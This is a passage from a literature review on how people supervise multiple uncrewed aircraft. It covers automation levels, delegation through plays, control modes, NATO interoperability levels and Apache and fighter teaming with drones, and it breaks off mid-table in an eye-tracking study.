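Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had people use up to four simulated drones to find targets, and compared manual control, management by consent and management by exception. Management by consent gave the best performance, the best awareness of the situation and the most trust. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues suggest this was because manual control did nothing to reduce the workload, while management by exception left people too little involved to make good decisions when they had to.

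The result appears to conflict with Cummings and Mitchell's, and with the ground robot experiment in which management by exception worked best. One difference is the kind of decision the software made. Cummings and Mitchell's software fired when an aircraft was armed and over its assigned target at the scheduled time, which required little interpretation. Software that searches for targets has to interpret sensor data, and a person is more likely to be able to improve on its decisions.

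In a 2022 experiment by Rebensky and colleagues, 41 people each completed four five-minute missions, watching video from four simulated drones. The drones flew themselves and photographed possible targets, which the participants had to classify as friendly, enemy or neutral. At the end of each mission, the participants chose a convoy route to avoid the enemy.

The amount of help changed from one mission to the next. Under manual control, the software found targets but did not classify them. In the advice condition, it suggested a classification, which the participant still had to enter. In the consent condition, it filled in the classification and waited for the participant to confirm it. In the "veto" condition, it classified the target and recorded the result immediately, though the participant could correct it later. This last condition is closer to level 7 on the ten-level scale than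 to management by exception, because the participant could not stop the software before it acted.

| Condition | Targets identified correctly | Workload score | Participants who chose a wrong route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 84.3% | 61.2 | 4 of 41 |
| Advice | 85.0% | 60.8 | 0 of 41 |
| Consent | 89.1% | 54.0 | 1 of 41 |
| Veto | 88.5% | 52.6 | 2 of 41 |

Consent and veto produced significantly better identification and lower workload than manual control or advice, and did not differ significantly from each other. Advice barely helped because people still had to examine each picture and enter the answer. They may also have wondered why the software had labelled a soldier as an enemy, since it gave no reasons.

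The differences were small in practice. The software missed two of 26 targets on each mission and misclassified two of those it found. Without an operator, it would have identified 22 correctly, or about 85 per cent. By that calculation, a person using consent or veto added only about one correct target per mission.

In the veto condition, participants corrected the fewest of the software's classification errors and found the fewest of the targets it had missed, a drawback not visible in the overall score. Route choices followed the same pattern, but there were too few mistakes to draw a conclusion. For a task like this, consent seems the better choice because it reduced workload almost as much as veto and kept people more alert to errors.

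### Why reliable software can make people careless

Operators who must approve a drone's proposals do not always check them. Dunlap (2006) tested combat drones that proposed targets and routes for the operator to accept, reject or replace. The proposals were usually correct, and operators began to accept them automatically. With more automation, they approved more attacks on things that were not targets. This automation bias makes the operator's approval a much weaker safeguard than it appears.

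Accepting the software's proposals without checking them is sensible most of the time. If the software is right 19 times out of 20, a busy operator who checks every proposal spends most of that effort confirming correct answers. But an operator who skips the checks also leaves the wrong proposal unchecked.

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper found that when automation was less reliable, people trusted it less as the number of drones increased. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes an Air Force experiment in which people took longer to plan routes with a high level of automation because they spent time checking an imperfect aid's answers.

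Dixon and Wickens compared perfect and faulty automation for people monitoring several drones. Reliable automation reduced the workload and allowed one person to handle more than one drone, but performance still fell when the workload rose, even with perfect automation.

Another danger is slow recovery, because an operator who has left an aircraft to the software must first work out where it is and what it was about to do while the aircraft waits. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure this delay separately, because mouse clicks showed when an operator selected an aircraft but not when they understood its situation. Boredom can also reduce awareness, so reducing the workload further does not always help.

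In two experiments by Ruff and Calhoun, people assigned tasks to several drones and then planned new routes for them. They worked faster when both steps had a similar level of automation than when one was highly automated and the other mostly manual. In the second experiment, which had a heavier workload, there were signs of mode errors, in which people acted on a mistaken belief about how the software was set. Rating each function's automation separately may therefore be a good way to describe a system, but giving functions different levels may confuse the operator, at least when one task leads directly to the next.

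People can still improve on what software does alone. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues tested a system in which simulated vehicles bid for tasks and each task went to the highest bidder. The software planned only short search paths, so it could overlook distant areas. The operator told it where else to search, identified hostile targets and approved weapon release. Human guidance improved results by up to 50 per cent, but brought no significant improvement in tasks that needed fast, precise calculation.

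### Experienced operators

Most participants in these experiments had never operated a military drone, which might explain some of their difficulties. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, instead tested reservists and other experienced operators in a simulated military control room. They found that an operator's ability to control several aircraft depended heavily on what "control" meant.

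Five operators first monitored only engine readings and other signs of the aircraft's health. With a paper checklist, they took five minutes to check one aircraft and found monitoring five exhausting. Coloured warnings and simpler displays raised the number they could monitor to between 15 and 17. When the researchers added graphs to help diagnose faults, operators found the cause in under five minutes in 95 per cent of cases, compared with an average of 13 minutes before. But they managed only ten aircraft, because they spent more time investigating each fault.

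Using the cameras was much harder. Ten operators tracking a vehicle through a town kept the camera locked on it for 42 per cent of the time with two linked drones and 31 per cent with one. When they then had to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline with three drones, seven of the ten gave up before the end.

In a later test, one person could manage three drones with tools that made a drone repeat a camera path or follow another drone. That person missed 3 per cent of vehicles leaving a building, while a team of three operators without the tools missed 1 per cent. But the team reported the same vehicle more than once in 25 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for the single operator. The team also took 13 minutes to settle into the task, while the single operator took three and a half. With four drones, single operators felt lost and sometimes ignored one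 drone completely. A team of four also struggled with four drones, because they spent a long time coordinating and often reported the same incident more than once.

In a naval trial, McGuire and Monarrez (2021), in *Effectiveness of Human-Autonomy Teams in UAV Operations*, observed six operators of the ScanEagle, a small surveillance drone, at a control station set up for four simulated aircraft. In some scenarios, several aircraft had engine failures or climbed uncontrollably, so the operators had to decide which to save first and keep the others apart.

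Five of the six operators violated airspace limits when managing more than one aircraft. Aircraft also collided, and operators misdiagnosed some faults and missed others. Operators reported tunnel vision while handling emergencies. Their pupils widened as the number of aircraft increased, a sign of greater mental effort. McGuire and Monarrez concluded that ScanEagle operators were not ready to control several aircraft at once.

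The trial put six people through deliberately severe emergencies, so it cannot provide an accident rate for routine flights. It does show why it is dangerous to base staffing on an average fan-out. An operator who has plenty of time for four working aircraft may have far too little when two of them fail together.

### From the laboratory to combat

The experienced operators also had trouble with three camera feeds, which suggests that the limits are not just a result of testing students. Training still matters, though. More than half of Rebensky's participants had no drone experience, and preparation typically consisted of about ten minutes of slides and a three-minute practice mission. Trained soldiers might recognise targets better and know when to distrust the software.

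Combat would probably make some parts of the job harder than they were in the simulators, where vehicles were usually identical, sessions were short and nobody was in danger. A soldier may also have to handle jamming, radio calls and orders from a commander during a long shift. Enemies can create several problems at once or exploit the software's known errors. The causes of failure found in the experiments, such as queues, unnoticed problems and careless approval, are therefore a more reliable guide to combat than the numbers measured.

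*FleetScape* (2026) tested a mixed-reality display with six expert drone pilots and used fan-out to choose a theoretical fleet size for the study. It did not repeat the 2022 comparison of automation levels, which still needs testing with trained military operators and longer missions.

Duke University's *Experimental Overview* describes a planned comparison that bears on whether someone who supervises a drone should also learn to fly it by hand. The researchers planned to recruit 36 people from the university to inspect a damaged nuclear reactor with one drone. One group would train and fly with joysticks, and another with waypoints. A third would train with both but use waypoints on the mission. After the drone reached the reactor's control panel, an explosion would block the way back and force the operator to find another route.

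Zhou, Zhu and colleagues report in *The Impact of Different Levels of Autonomy and Training* that people using the supervisory interface completed the task more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. People trained in both manual and supervisory control were worse at choosing the right control action at the right time than those trained only in supervisory control. Manual training may have taught habits that did not suit waypoint control.

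This result is a reason to test training programmes before assuming that teaching more skills is better, but it is weak evidence against giving operators both control modes. The participants who had learned both modes could not switch to joysticks during the mission, so the experiment did not test whether manual control would have helped them when the route back disappeared.

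## Experiments with plays and switchable control modes

Other researchers have let operators switch between control modes during a mission, which the Duke experiment did not allow. Most of them built their systems around plays.

### Delegating to software

The idea comes from how people delegate work to one another. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes delegation as setting a task broadly or in detail while leaving the subordinate some authority over how to do it. The supervisor remains responsible for the outcome. In *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation* (2007), Miller and the psychologist Raja Parasuraman argue that the two sides need a shared model of the task that divides large tasks into smaller ones. They compare this model to a sports team's playbook, in which a coach's short call stands for a plan every player has learned.

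Miller lists five kinds of instruction a supervisor can give, each of which requires the software to do something different. The examples here apply them to two drones watching a road.

| What the operator gives | What the software must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it cannot | "Keep the whole road in view until noon" |
| A full or partial plan | Follow it whatever the outcome, or report that it cannot | "One drone flies up the road while the other flies down it" |
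| A prohibition | Avoid the action or situation if possible, and report if not | "Stay west of the river" |
| A requirement | Include the action or situation if possible, and report if not | "Have a camera on the bridge at ten o'clock" |
| A priority | Choose the option that scores best on the operator's stated values | "Following a truck matters more than covering an empty stretch" |

The difference between a goal and a plan matters when conditions change. Suppose low cloud covers the northern half of the road. If the operator gave a goal, the software should look for another way to see the road, perhaps by sending a drone below the cloud. If the operator gave only a plan, both drones can keep following it, flying back and forth above the cloud without seeing the road below. An operator who delegates by plan therefore has to keep checking that the plan still serves its purpose.

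One of Miller's early prototypes, for planning combat drone missions, accepted plans and requirements. An operator who chose the play "airfield denial" had to supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The software's task model already contained the approach, the attack and the departure. The operator could then leave the rest to the software, and as few as five selections could produce a workable plan for several aircraft. The operator could also specify the formation, height limits and individual waypoints. If the aircraft lacked the fuel to reach the targets, the software reported that the plan would not work.

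### Watching a road with two aircraft

To call the play "watch this road" with two aircraft, the operator needs to give only the task, the road and the number of aircraft, but can also set any of the other details.

| Part of the play | The operator may fix it | If the operator leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Names two particular drones | Software picks two by travel time and fuel |
| Routes | Places waypoints or marks an area to avoid | Software calculates routes from the drones' current positions |
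| Division of the road | Gives each drone one half | Software divides the road or sends both drones along all of it |
| Cameras | Holds one camera on a junction | Both cameras sweep along the road |
| A truck appears | Asks for an alert and nothing more | The drones do whatever the play's author specified |
| End of the task | Sets a time | The drones continue until the operator stops them or fuel runs low |

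Software calculates some of the details that an operator leaves open during the mission, but a designer or staff officer chose others when writing the play, perhaps years earlier. If the default response to a truck is to send one drone after it, whoever wrote the play has already decided that half the road may go unwatched. The operator has the authority to change the default, but has to know that it exists.

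Fern, Draper and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control*, tested a play much like this one. The operator selected the drones or let the software choose from those the operator controlled. The software then generated flight paths around the road and swept the cameras along it.

### Four modes for one aircraft

Calling a play is a clumsy way to make one aircraft turn immediately. In *Enabling Dynamic Delegation Interactions with Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Miller, Draper and colleagues (2013) wanted operators to have as much flexibility as a supervisor who instructs, redirects and overrules well-trained people. The Air Force Research Laboratory therefore proposed two modes between flying by hand and calling a full play. In *Human Autonomy Integration*, NASA engineer Shively describes the four modes and credits them to Draper's 2014 work. The last column below adds examples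 for a drone watching a road.

| Mode | What the pilot does | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| Stick and throttle | Flies the aircraft by hand | The automation is misbehaving |
| "Noodle" | Uses stick and throttle to define the aircraft's path over the near future | The drone has to follow a winding valley |
| Short manoeuvre | Speaks a command such as "hook left" | A truck turns off the road |
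| Full play | Speaks a command, settles the plan with the software and lets it carry out the steps | The drone has hours of routine watching ahead |

Satellite delay should also affect the noodle less than direct hand flying. If the pilot sets the next stretch of the path in advance, a command delayed by two seconds can still reach the aircraft before it starts that stretch.

Shively thinks the choice of mode should depend on the mission, the operator's condition and the surroundings. He gives no rules for switching, but his example of delivery drones implies that a pilot would take manual control in abnormal situations and use a small "nudge" to move the aircraft 25 feet to the left before it drops a package. Combat can demand more drastic movements. *Human Performance Wing gives RPA pilots more dynamic maneuvering ability* (Long, 2011) describes an Air Force project to let remote pilots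 manoeuvre more freely, because many missions require quick reactions and an aircraft's full performance.

In a NASA experiment that Shively summarises, pilots of simulated drones responded to instructions from air traffic control using waypoints alone, an autopilot with quick inputs, or stick and throttle. With waypoints alone, they did significantly worse on every part of the response measured. A controller who says "turn left now" is asking for a heading, and a pilot with only waypoints has to convert that heading into points on a map. Pilots also responded significantly faster with the quick autopilot than with waypoints, so the result supports giving them a fast way to command a turn, though this doesn't have to be a stick.

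A second control mode is of little use if switching to it takes too long. Shively reproduces an Air Force list of faults in the Reaper's control station, one of which was that turning on the autopilot could take 22 keystrokes.

### Capturing a flag with plays and waypoints

The most direct evidence that operators benefit from having two modes comes from RoboFlag, a computer game in which a player directs a team of simulated robots to capture the flag of an opponent with the same number of robots. For *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision of multiple robots* (2005), Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues had people play the game with automated plays, waypoints or both.

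In one experiment, a delegation interface raised the success rate and shortened missions when players could not predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. In another, players did best when they could use both plays and waypoints, though they reported slightly more workload. Combining them probably helped because a play responds to the same situation in the same way every time. A player who can also place waypoints can leave most of the team on a defensive play and send one robot through a gap the play was not written to exploit.

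The last experiment compared eight interfaces. Furukawa, who worked on it, explains in *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface* that they differed in the types of command players could give and how players could group the robots. Players could command robots by waypoint, by a play such as "patrol border", or by a "superplay" that set a strategy for several robots at once. They could address one robot, all of them or any number they chose. The four restricted interfaces fixed both the type of command and the grouping, while the most flexible one let the player choose both.

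Players did better with the flexible interfaces when they had four robots, but not when they had eight. They reported a higher workload with eight robots than with four, and a higher workload when they had only waypoints than when they had plays.

Furukawa's explanation is that choosing a mode adds to the player's work. A player with eight robots has less time to watch the game when they must first choose between a waypoint, a play and a superplay, and then decide which robots should receive it. To test this, Furukawa built a computer model of the player and ran 1,000 simulated trials for each interface. Estimated workload was high with the most flexible interface, especially with eight robots.

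Furukawa assumed in the model that people take longer to decide when they have more options, so the model shows that the explanation is consistent with the results, but not that it is correct. Furukawa also had to change an assumption after the first run underestimated the workload of commanding all the robots together.

The RoboFlag results partly support giving operators several control modes. Players did better with a mixture of modes when they had attention to spare, but this benefit disappeared when the team grew. Parasuraman and colleagues did not find that flexibility made players perform worse with eight robots, so the result does not justify removing waypoint control from operators of large teams. It does suggest that these operators need a simple default that requires few choices.

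### Six pairs sharing a fleet

The experiment by Fern and colleagues was closer to a military mission, and it let two people share the drones. Six pairs of young men used three or five simulated drones to watch a building entrance in a town and a road in a suburb. They had to mark civilian vehicles, track military ones, attack any military vehicle that acquired a gun, and answer chat messages. They had to confirm each target with a second drone's camera before attacking.

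Each pair worked under three conditions. In the "manual" condition, they set waypoints and pointed the cameras by hand, but an autopilot flew the drones between waypoints. In the "tools" condition, they also had camera aids that could show every drone's line of sight, keep a camera covering the same patch of ground, or link several cameras to one point. In the "plays" condition, they had three plays instead of these aids, for watching a place, watching a road and preparing an attack. The attack play pointed the cameras and put the laser and missile on standby, but a person still had to switch on the laser and fire.

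| Average result | Manual | Tools | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed vehicles attacked correctly | 56% | 32% | 60% |
| Time to attack in the town | 65 s | 32 s | 33 s |
| Civilian vehicles marked correctly | 58% | 60% | 66% |
| Chat messages answered | 64% | 54% | 55% |
| Time to answer a message | 28 s | 32 s | 24 s |
| Overall score | 62% | 48% | 66% |

Fern and colleagues conclude that plays gave the best performance overall, and the speed of attacks in the town supports this conclusion. Tall buildings and other traffic made it hard to find the target manually with a second camera, but the play did this quickly. Participants also marked more civilian vehicles with plays than in either other condition, although no play did the marking for them. The researchers take this as a sign that plays freed some of the participants' attention.

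However, plays and manual control did not differ significantly in overall score, the accuracy of attacks, the time attacks took on the suburban road, or the tracking of military vehicles. Participants answered fewer messages with plays. The difference was only about half a message out of the six in each eight-minute mission, but it may mean that they concentrated too narrowly on the cameras. They reported the same workload in all three conditions.

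Participants found the tools about as easy to use as the plays, yet attacked far fewer targets correctly with them than with no aids at all. This suggests that designers should not add options for their own sake. A play such as "watch this road" matched one of the participants' tasks exactly, whereas they had to work out when linked cameras would help. Experienced operators might have used the tools better. These participants played video games for at least ten hours a week, but none had military or piloting experience.

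The researchers had written the plays for this mission, an advantage that plays would often lack in combat. Fern and colleagues warn that a small set of plays is unlikely to suit situations in which tasks change frequently. If the truck on the road stopped at a bridge and its passengers walked off in two directions, the road play would keep both cameras sweeping the road, and no other play follows people on foot. The operator would need to steer the cameras by hand, or at least change the play quickly, before the passengers disappeared. The possibility of such an event is a stronger reason to keep manual control available than any of the scores, though the experiment did not include one.

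### One operator and a dozen vehicles

IMPACT, a control station built by the Air Force Research Laboratory and its partners, offers far more plays. Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017) report in *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* that it let one operator effectively manage a dozen simulated vehicles while defending a military base.

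*Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface for Unmanned Vehicle Tasks* (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022) describes an interface in which the operator can ask for a building to be watched from the air. The software recommends an aircraft based on fuel and travel time, calculates a route around no-fly zones, monitors progress and alerts the operator if the aircraft is going to arrive late. The operator can also add details that the software lacks, such as poor visibility, or build a play step by step. For the most manual control, the operator can direct a vehicle's movements with keyboard and mouse.

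In the laboratory's larger experiment, eight people with relevant military experience commanded four aircraft, four ground vehicles and four boats, with 25 plays to choose from. After a full day of training, each completed two one-hour missions with IMPACT and two with an existing type of control station that had no plays. They did better on several measures with IMPACT and needed significantly fewer mouse clicks to start vehicles on tasks.

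This is good evidence for plays, but it does not show how much the operators gained from also being able to take manual control. A separate sensor operator did the hardest part of the job, interpreting the video. The experienced operators tested by Porat and colleagues struggled with only three cameras. A dozen is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many vehicles one person can direct only if someone else interprets the video.

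The experiment also gave operators a choice of input device, which is different from a choice of control mode. They could call any play by mouse, touchscreen or speech, but made 385 of their 388 calls by mouse, three by speech and none by touch. The speech software got about 23 per cent of the words wrong even when operators used permitted phrases. Two operators who called plays by voice moved on to other plays before confirming them, so those calls took an average of 14 minutes to complete.

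Operators used speech for most of their questions to the software, such as which vehicle could reach a place soonest. They also differed in which on-screen menu they preferred for calling plays. Several ways to give a command may therefore be worth offering if each has a clear use, but three devices that all did the same thing added little here.

An operator managing many plays must also remember why each one is running. Frost and colleagues had 24 people use a task list designed for teams on IMPACT, half with a human partner and half with an automated one. The participants rated the list highly but wanted a clearer link between each task and its plays. In response, the designers gave each task and its plays the same colour, but had not yet tested the change.

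### Who may change the mode

In RoboFlag and IMPACT, the operator decided when to use a play and when to take more direct control. Researchers call this adaptable automation, as opposed to adaptive automation, in which the machine switches the control mode.

*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* describes a test of adaptive automation. Participants supervised a simulated drone and a ground robot. They identified targets in the drone's video, found new routes when the robot met an obstacle, answered messages and watched a map for changes. In the manual condition, they did everything themselves. In the static condition, software took over target identification at a fixed point in the mission. In the adaptive condition, the software did so only if a participant had noticed fewer than half of the changes on the map.

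After the point when automated help could begin, participants noticed more map changes in both automated conditions than in the manual one, and reported less workload. They noticed the most in the adaptive condition, and their answers to questions about the enemy threat followed the same pattern. In an earlier study of military air traffic controllers (Hilburn et al., 1997), a tool for planning aircraft descents reduced workload more when it came on only in heavy traffic than when it was on all the time.

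These results compare adaptive automation with fixed automation, not with adaptable automation, in which the operator switches modes. The evidence for adaptable automation comes mainly from the RoboFlag experiments, which compared it with interfaces that offered less choice. No direct comparison shows which is better, and loose terminology makes the evidence look more complete than it is. For example, *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload* (Freedy, Weltman and colleagues, 2007) cites RoboFlag as proof that "adaptive" automation beats static automation, although RoboFlag's players switched modes themselves.

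Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe the choice of who controls the mode as a trade between workload and unpredictability. An operator who controls it has one more decision to make, often at the busiest moment. If the machine controls it, a task may pass between operator and machine without warning. Freedy and colleagues think that the surprise of a change made without the operator's knowledge or approval could do more harm than the automation does good. Operators who are proud of their manual skill may also refuse to let a computer decide when they can use it.

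Measuring overload quickly enough is another difficulty. Performance measures can take tens of seconds to many minutes to show a problem. If three vehicles need help at once and the operator deals with them within a minute, the software may take over a task just after the crisis has passed. Signals from the operator's body, such as heart rate, could trigger a change sooner, but as of 2007 researchers had not yet shown that these signals worked reliably in the field.

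Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommend that the first adaptive systems leave the decision to change modes with the operator. The software could ask permission to take over (management by consent), or announce that it will do so unless the operator objects (management by exception). To protect a vehicle's crew, they would let certain safety responses start without permission.

That division makes sense for a drone watching a road. Software could warn the operator and then take over the route unless the operator objects, because the operator can usually reverse the change with little harm. Handing control back needs more care. The software must confirm that an overloaded operator has accepted the task, because otherwise nobody may be doing it.

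### The cost of having several modes

Every extra mode takes time to learn. In the study by Fern and colleagues, participants had about an hour of practice in the simulator, then a briefing and two more practice missions for each condition. That was enough to learn the plays but apparently not the camera tools. The operators of IMPACT needed a day to learn. The Duke experiment suggested that learning a second mode may also interfere with using the first.

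More modes also create more opportunities for mode confusion, the kind of error that contributed to the Nogales crash. It can occur even without a change of console, whenever one control has different effects in different modes. The noodle could cause it, because pushing the stick left banks the aircraft in manual mode but bends its future path in noodle mode. A pilot who has forgotten which mode is active may push harder when the aircraft does not respond at once, and order a much sharper turn than intended.

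Because of this problem, *An Assessment of Pilot Control Interfaces for Unmanned Aircraft* recommends a "modeless" design, in which an input has the same effect whenever the pilot makes it. Four modes that share a stick are hard to reconcile with this recommendation, but a station could still offer several ways of commanding an aircraft. It could use the stick only for direct flying, a button for short manoeuvres and the map for plays, so that moving the stick would always mean taking manual control.

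If a system still has switchable modes, the operator needs to see which one is active without asking. IMPACT's map used white for routine patrols, dark grey for vehicles under manual control and a separate colour for each play. The display should also show what a change of mode will switch off, such as the stall protection that the Reaper pilot in Nevada lost.

Skill loss is harder to measure in a laboratory. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo list it among the known dangers of fixed automation, but their experiments do not measure it, and a study lasting a day or two could hardly do so. The danger is greatest for a mode that operators keep for emergencies. A pilot who calls plays for months and then has to fly by hand does so with a faulty aircraft and little recent practice. An air force that wants hand flying as a backup has to schedule regular practice, or its operators may no longer be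 able to use the manual mode.

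## Controlling uncrewed aircraft from a cockpit

The operators in those experiments sat at desks and had no aircraft of their own to fly. A helicopter or fighter pilot who directs drones also has to fly, avoid enemy fire and talk to other units, and directing the drones leaves less time for those jobs. The drone often belongs to another unit with its own operators on the ground, so the pilot and those operators must agree on who controls which part of it.

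### Five levels of interoperability

NATO grades this sharing of control in STANAG 4586, a standard meant to let one control station work with different countries' drones. Many drones had their own radio links and message formats, so only their own stations could command them. The standard defines common messages, and software for each type of drone translates between these and the drone's own format. The control station can be on the ground, at sea or in another aircraft.

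| Level | What the person can do | Example with a helicopter crew |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receive the drone's pictures and data second-hand | A headquarters forwards the video |
| 2 | Receive them directly from the drone | The crew watches the video live |
| 3 | Control the payload, such as a camera | The crew aims the camera |
| 4 | Control the drone's flight, except launch and landing | The crew sends the drone to another valley |
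| 5 | Control launch and landing | The drone's own ground crew usually keeps this job |

Edition 3 of the standard defines the levels as independent, so a crew can control the camera without controlling the flight, or the reverse. GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, instead describes Level 5 as Level 4 plus launch and landing. The Predator's separate launch and mission crews divide the work at the boundary between Levels 4 and 5.

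A level is also ambiguous unless the payload is specified. The standard counts weapons as payloads, so Level 3 could mean aiming a camera on one drone and commanding a missile on another.

Levels of interoperability describe how much of the drone a person may control, not how much of the work is automated. Two crews can both have Level 4 control even if one places every waypoint and the other approves a route proposed by software. A soldier who only watches the video has Level 2 access whether a person or software is flying the drone. Raising a cockpit's level of interoperability therefore gives its crew more possible tasks, and only automation can relieve them of some.

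NATO's standard assumes some automation. The software for each type of drone handles commands that need an immediate response, so the common part of the control station does not have to. The standard does not specify how skilled the operator must be. It assumes that at Levels 3 to 5 someone outside the drone's own unit may be operating it, but the armed forces must set the procedures for this and agree separately on who may take control and when.

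### Apache crews and their drones

In the US Army's two-seat Apache attack helicopter, the pilot normally flies from the rear seat while the copilot-gunner in front runs the sensors and weapons. An upgrade that the Army tested in 2012 let crews work with the Gray Eagle drone at Levels 2 to 4. According to the *Lot 4 AH-64E Apache Attack Helicopter Follow-on Operational Test and Evaluation Report* (2014) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, a crew can receive the drone's video, store target locations, mark a target with the drone's laser and move the drone. The drone can view a target from above while the helicopter stays farther away.

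Before the upgrade entered service, *AH-64D Apache Longbow Aircrew Workload Assessment for Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Employment* (Durbin and Hicks, 2009) tested whether crews could cope with the extra work. Ten Apache pilots trained for two days, then flew escort missions in a simulator over Afghan terrain. A separate operator flew the drone when the crew did not. After each mission, the pilots rated their workload on a scale from 1 (insignificant) to 10 (so high that they abandoned the task). Two experienced pilots watched and gave their own ratings.

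| Average workload rating | Rear-seat pilot | Copilot-gunner |
|---|---|---|
| Crew's rating with a drone | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Crew's estimate for a similar mission without one | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Observers' rating with a drone | 4.3 | 4.9 |

The Army required a rating of no more than 6 and was aiming for 5, so the crews passed on both sets of ratings. The observers' ratings, however, put the gunner only just below the target. Durbin and Hicks note that observers usually rate workload higher than pilots do, probably because they see the whole battlefield and notice mistakes that the crew misses.

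Gunners rated their workload slightly lower with a drone than without one. They said that the extra sensor added work but that the view from above made targets easier to find. This evidence is limited because they had just flown the missions with a drone but only estimated their workload for similar missions without one. Averages also don't show when workload was highest. Several pilots commented that evasive manoeuvres took so much effort that they could not use the drone at the same time.

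Eye tracking showed that the gunners spent 49 per cent of the time looking at the display with the drone's video and 6 per cent looking out of the window. The drone was probably not the reason they looked outside so little, since in the one mission flown without it, the gunner did so for only 2 per cent of the time. The rear-seat pilot looked outside for about 75 per cent of the time. The gunner could look outside so rarely because the pilot was flying the aircraft.

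Gunners still occasionally missed radio calls or let the helicopter's own sensor drift. On several occasions, crews flew close to or over their targets, or fired missiles when the positions of the helicopter and drone were outside the permitted limits. Durbin and Hicks attributed this to limited training and displays that did not show those positions clearly enough. The observers nevertheless rated all ten missions successful.

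Trials with real aircraft exposed a different problem with the link between helicopter and drone. In 2012 the Army flew 28 mock battles in California with five upgraded Apaches, five older ones and one Gray Eagle drone. DOT&E found that crews could consistently receive the drone's video but had some difficulty gaining and keeping control of its camera. When the video provided useful intelligence, crews in upgraded Apaches found and attacked targets from farther away than crews in the older ones, and succeeded more often. Some of that advantage may have come from the upgraded helicopter's better flight performance.

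Seven years later, DOT&E still found that the teaming had limited effectiveness. Sharing video between helicopters, drones and ground stations was complicated, and several organisations had to agree on exact technical settings before each mission. The Army could not demonstrate its latest improvements to the link under operational conditions. Pilots said the newest Apache was easier to use and gave them less work than its predecessor, but the better cockpit had not made the teaming reliable.

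Drones have still helped Apache crews in combat. Lieutenant Colonel Pat Davis, who led an Army aviation battalion in Afghanistan, told Breaking Defense that drones had helped in about 60 per cent of his Apaches' direct-fire missions. He did not say how often the crews controlled the drones themselves. Given the test results, the crews may have needed only the video in many of those missions. A crew that watches the video while the ground operator flies the drone gets much of the benefit without taking on Level 3 or 4 control.

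More recent demonstrations have involved more aircraft and longer distances. The U.S. Army's *Aerial MUM-T reaches new heights at DPG* describes a live missile shot in October 2020 by an Apache working with a Gray Eagle and a smaller Shadow drone. *Accelerating Drone Dominance with Rapid Test and Evaluation* (Barnett, 2026) describes an Apache in an Alabama hangar taking control of a Gray Eagle, launched from Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, for a missile attack. This showed that the connection could work over a test network, but it could not measure a crew's workload in flight. A two-week test in January 2026 checked whether two versions of the Apache could work with a Gray Eagle, its ground station and other aircraft. The test produced one major and one minor incident report, according to the U.S. Army's *Center meets interoperability milestone across Army aviation platforms*.

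### Drones that accompany fighters

Many fighters have one seat, so the pilot also has to direct the drones. The US Air Force is developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, jet-powered drones meant to carry missiles or sensors alongside its fighters. The first two prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, flew in 2025.

In October 2025 an F-22 pilot used a tablet in the cockpit to direct an MQ-20, an older General Atomics jet drone, over a range in Nevada. Earlier that year, the pilots of an F-16 and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58 drones in an air combat exercise. A tablet is quick to install because engineers do not have to rewrite the software for the fighter's own displays. But the pilot has to look down and take a hand off the controls to use it.

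The pilot gives the drone tasks, such as patrolling an area or taking up a position, and software on the drone works out the steering, speed and spacing. Air Force officials say that a person will authorise any use of weapons, but that person need not be the pilot flying nearby. In an Australian test in December 2025, an MQ-28 drone flew with an F/A-18F fighter and shot down a target drone. According to Boeing, which makes the MQ-28, the fighter found and tracked the target, but the crew of an E-7A, a larger radar aircraft, gave permission to fire. Splitting the work this way leaves the fighter pilot free to fly, but the attack then depends on a good connection between all three aircraft.

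*Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) describes a cockpit display, designed at the German Aerospace Center, for a pilot with more drones to manage. The pilot sets objectives and priorities, and a planning system proposes how to assign the tasks. The display shows each plan's expected success rate, a score for meeting the objectives and a score for risk. Icons below the scores are grey for no problem, yellow for a moderate problem and red for a serious one. The pilot can open an icon for details, such as each drone's timetable.

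In one example, eight drones are attacking an airfield when a missile launcher appears near the runway. The current plan's icons turn red, and the system shows two alternatives side by side. One plan might destroy more targets, and the other might lose fewer drones. The pilot compares them on the map and chooses one. This is management by consent applied to a whole plan instead of a single action.

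The success rate calls for some caution because it combines the objectives and the risk into one number. Whoever decides how heavily a lost drone counts against a missed target has made part of the pilot's choice in advance, and a pilot in a hurry may look only at the top number. Ernst and colleagues developed the display with fighter pilots but had not yet tested it with them. Earlier studies with airline and drone pilots found that similar icons made faults easy to spot, but spotting faults is simpler than choosing a plan under fire.

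### Where is White?

A pilot can only judge a plan if they know roughly where the drones are. Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, measured this in Munich by tracking the eyes of five military helicopter pilots. The pilots sat in a helicopter simulator but did not have to fly it. They used a touchscreen to give 44 tasks to drones named after colours, starting with one drone and ending with seven. They were occasionally told to look at a particular drone, such as "White", and the researchers timed how long they took to find it on the map.

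| Drones | Responses measured | Median time | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 0.48 s | 0.74 s |
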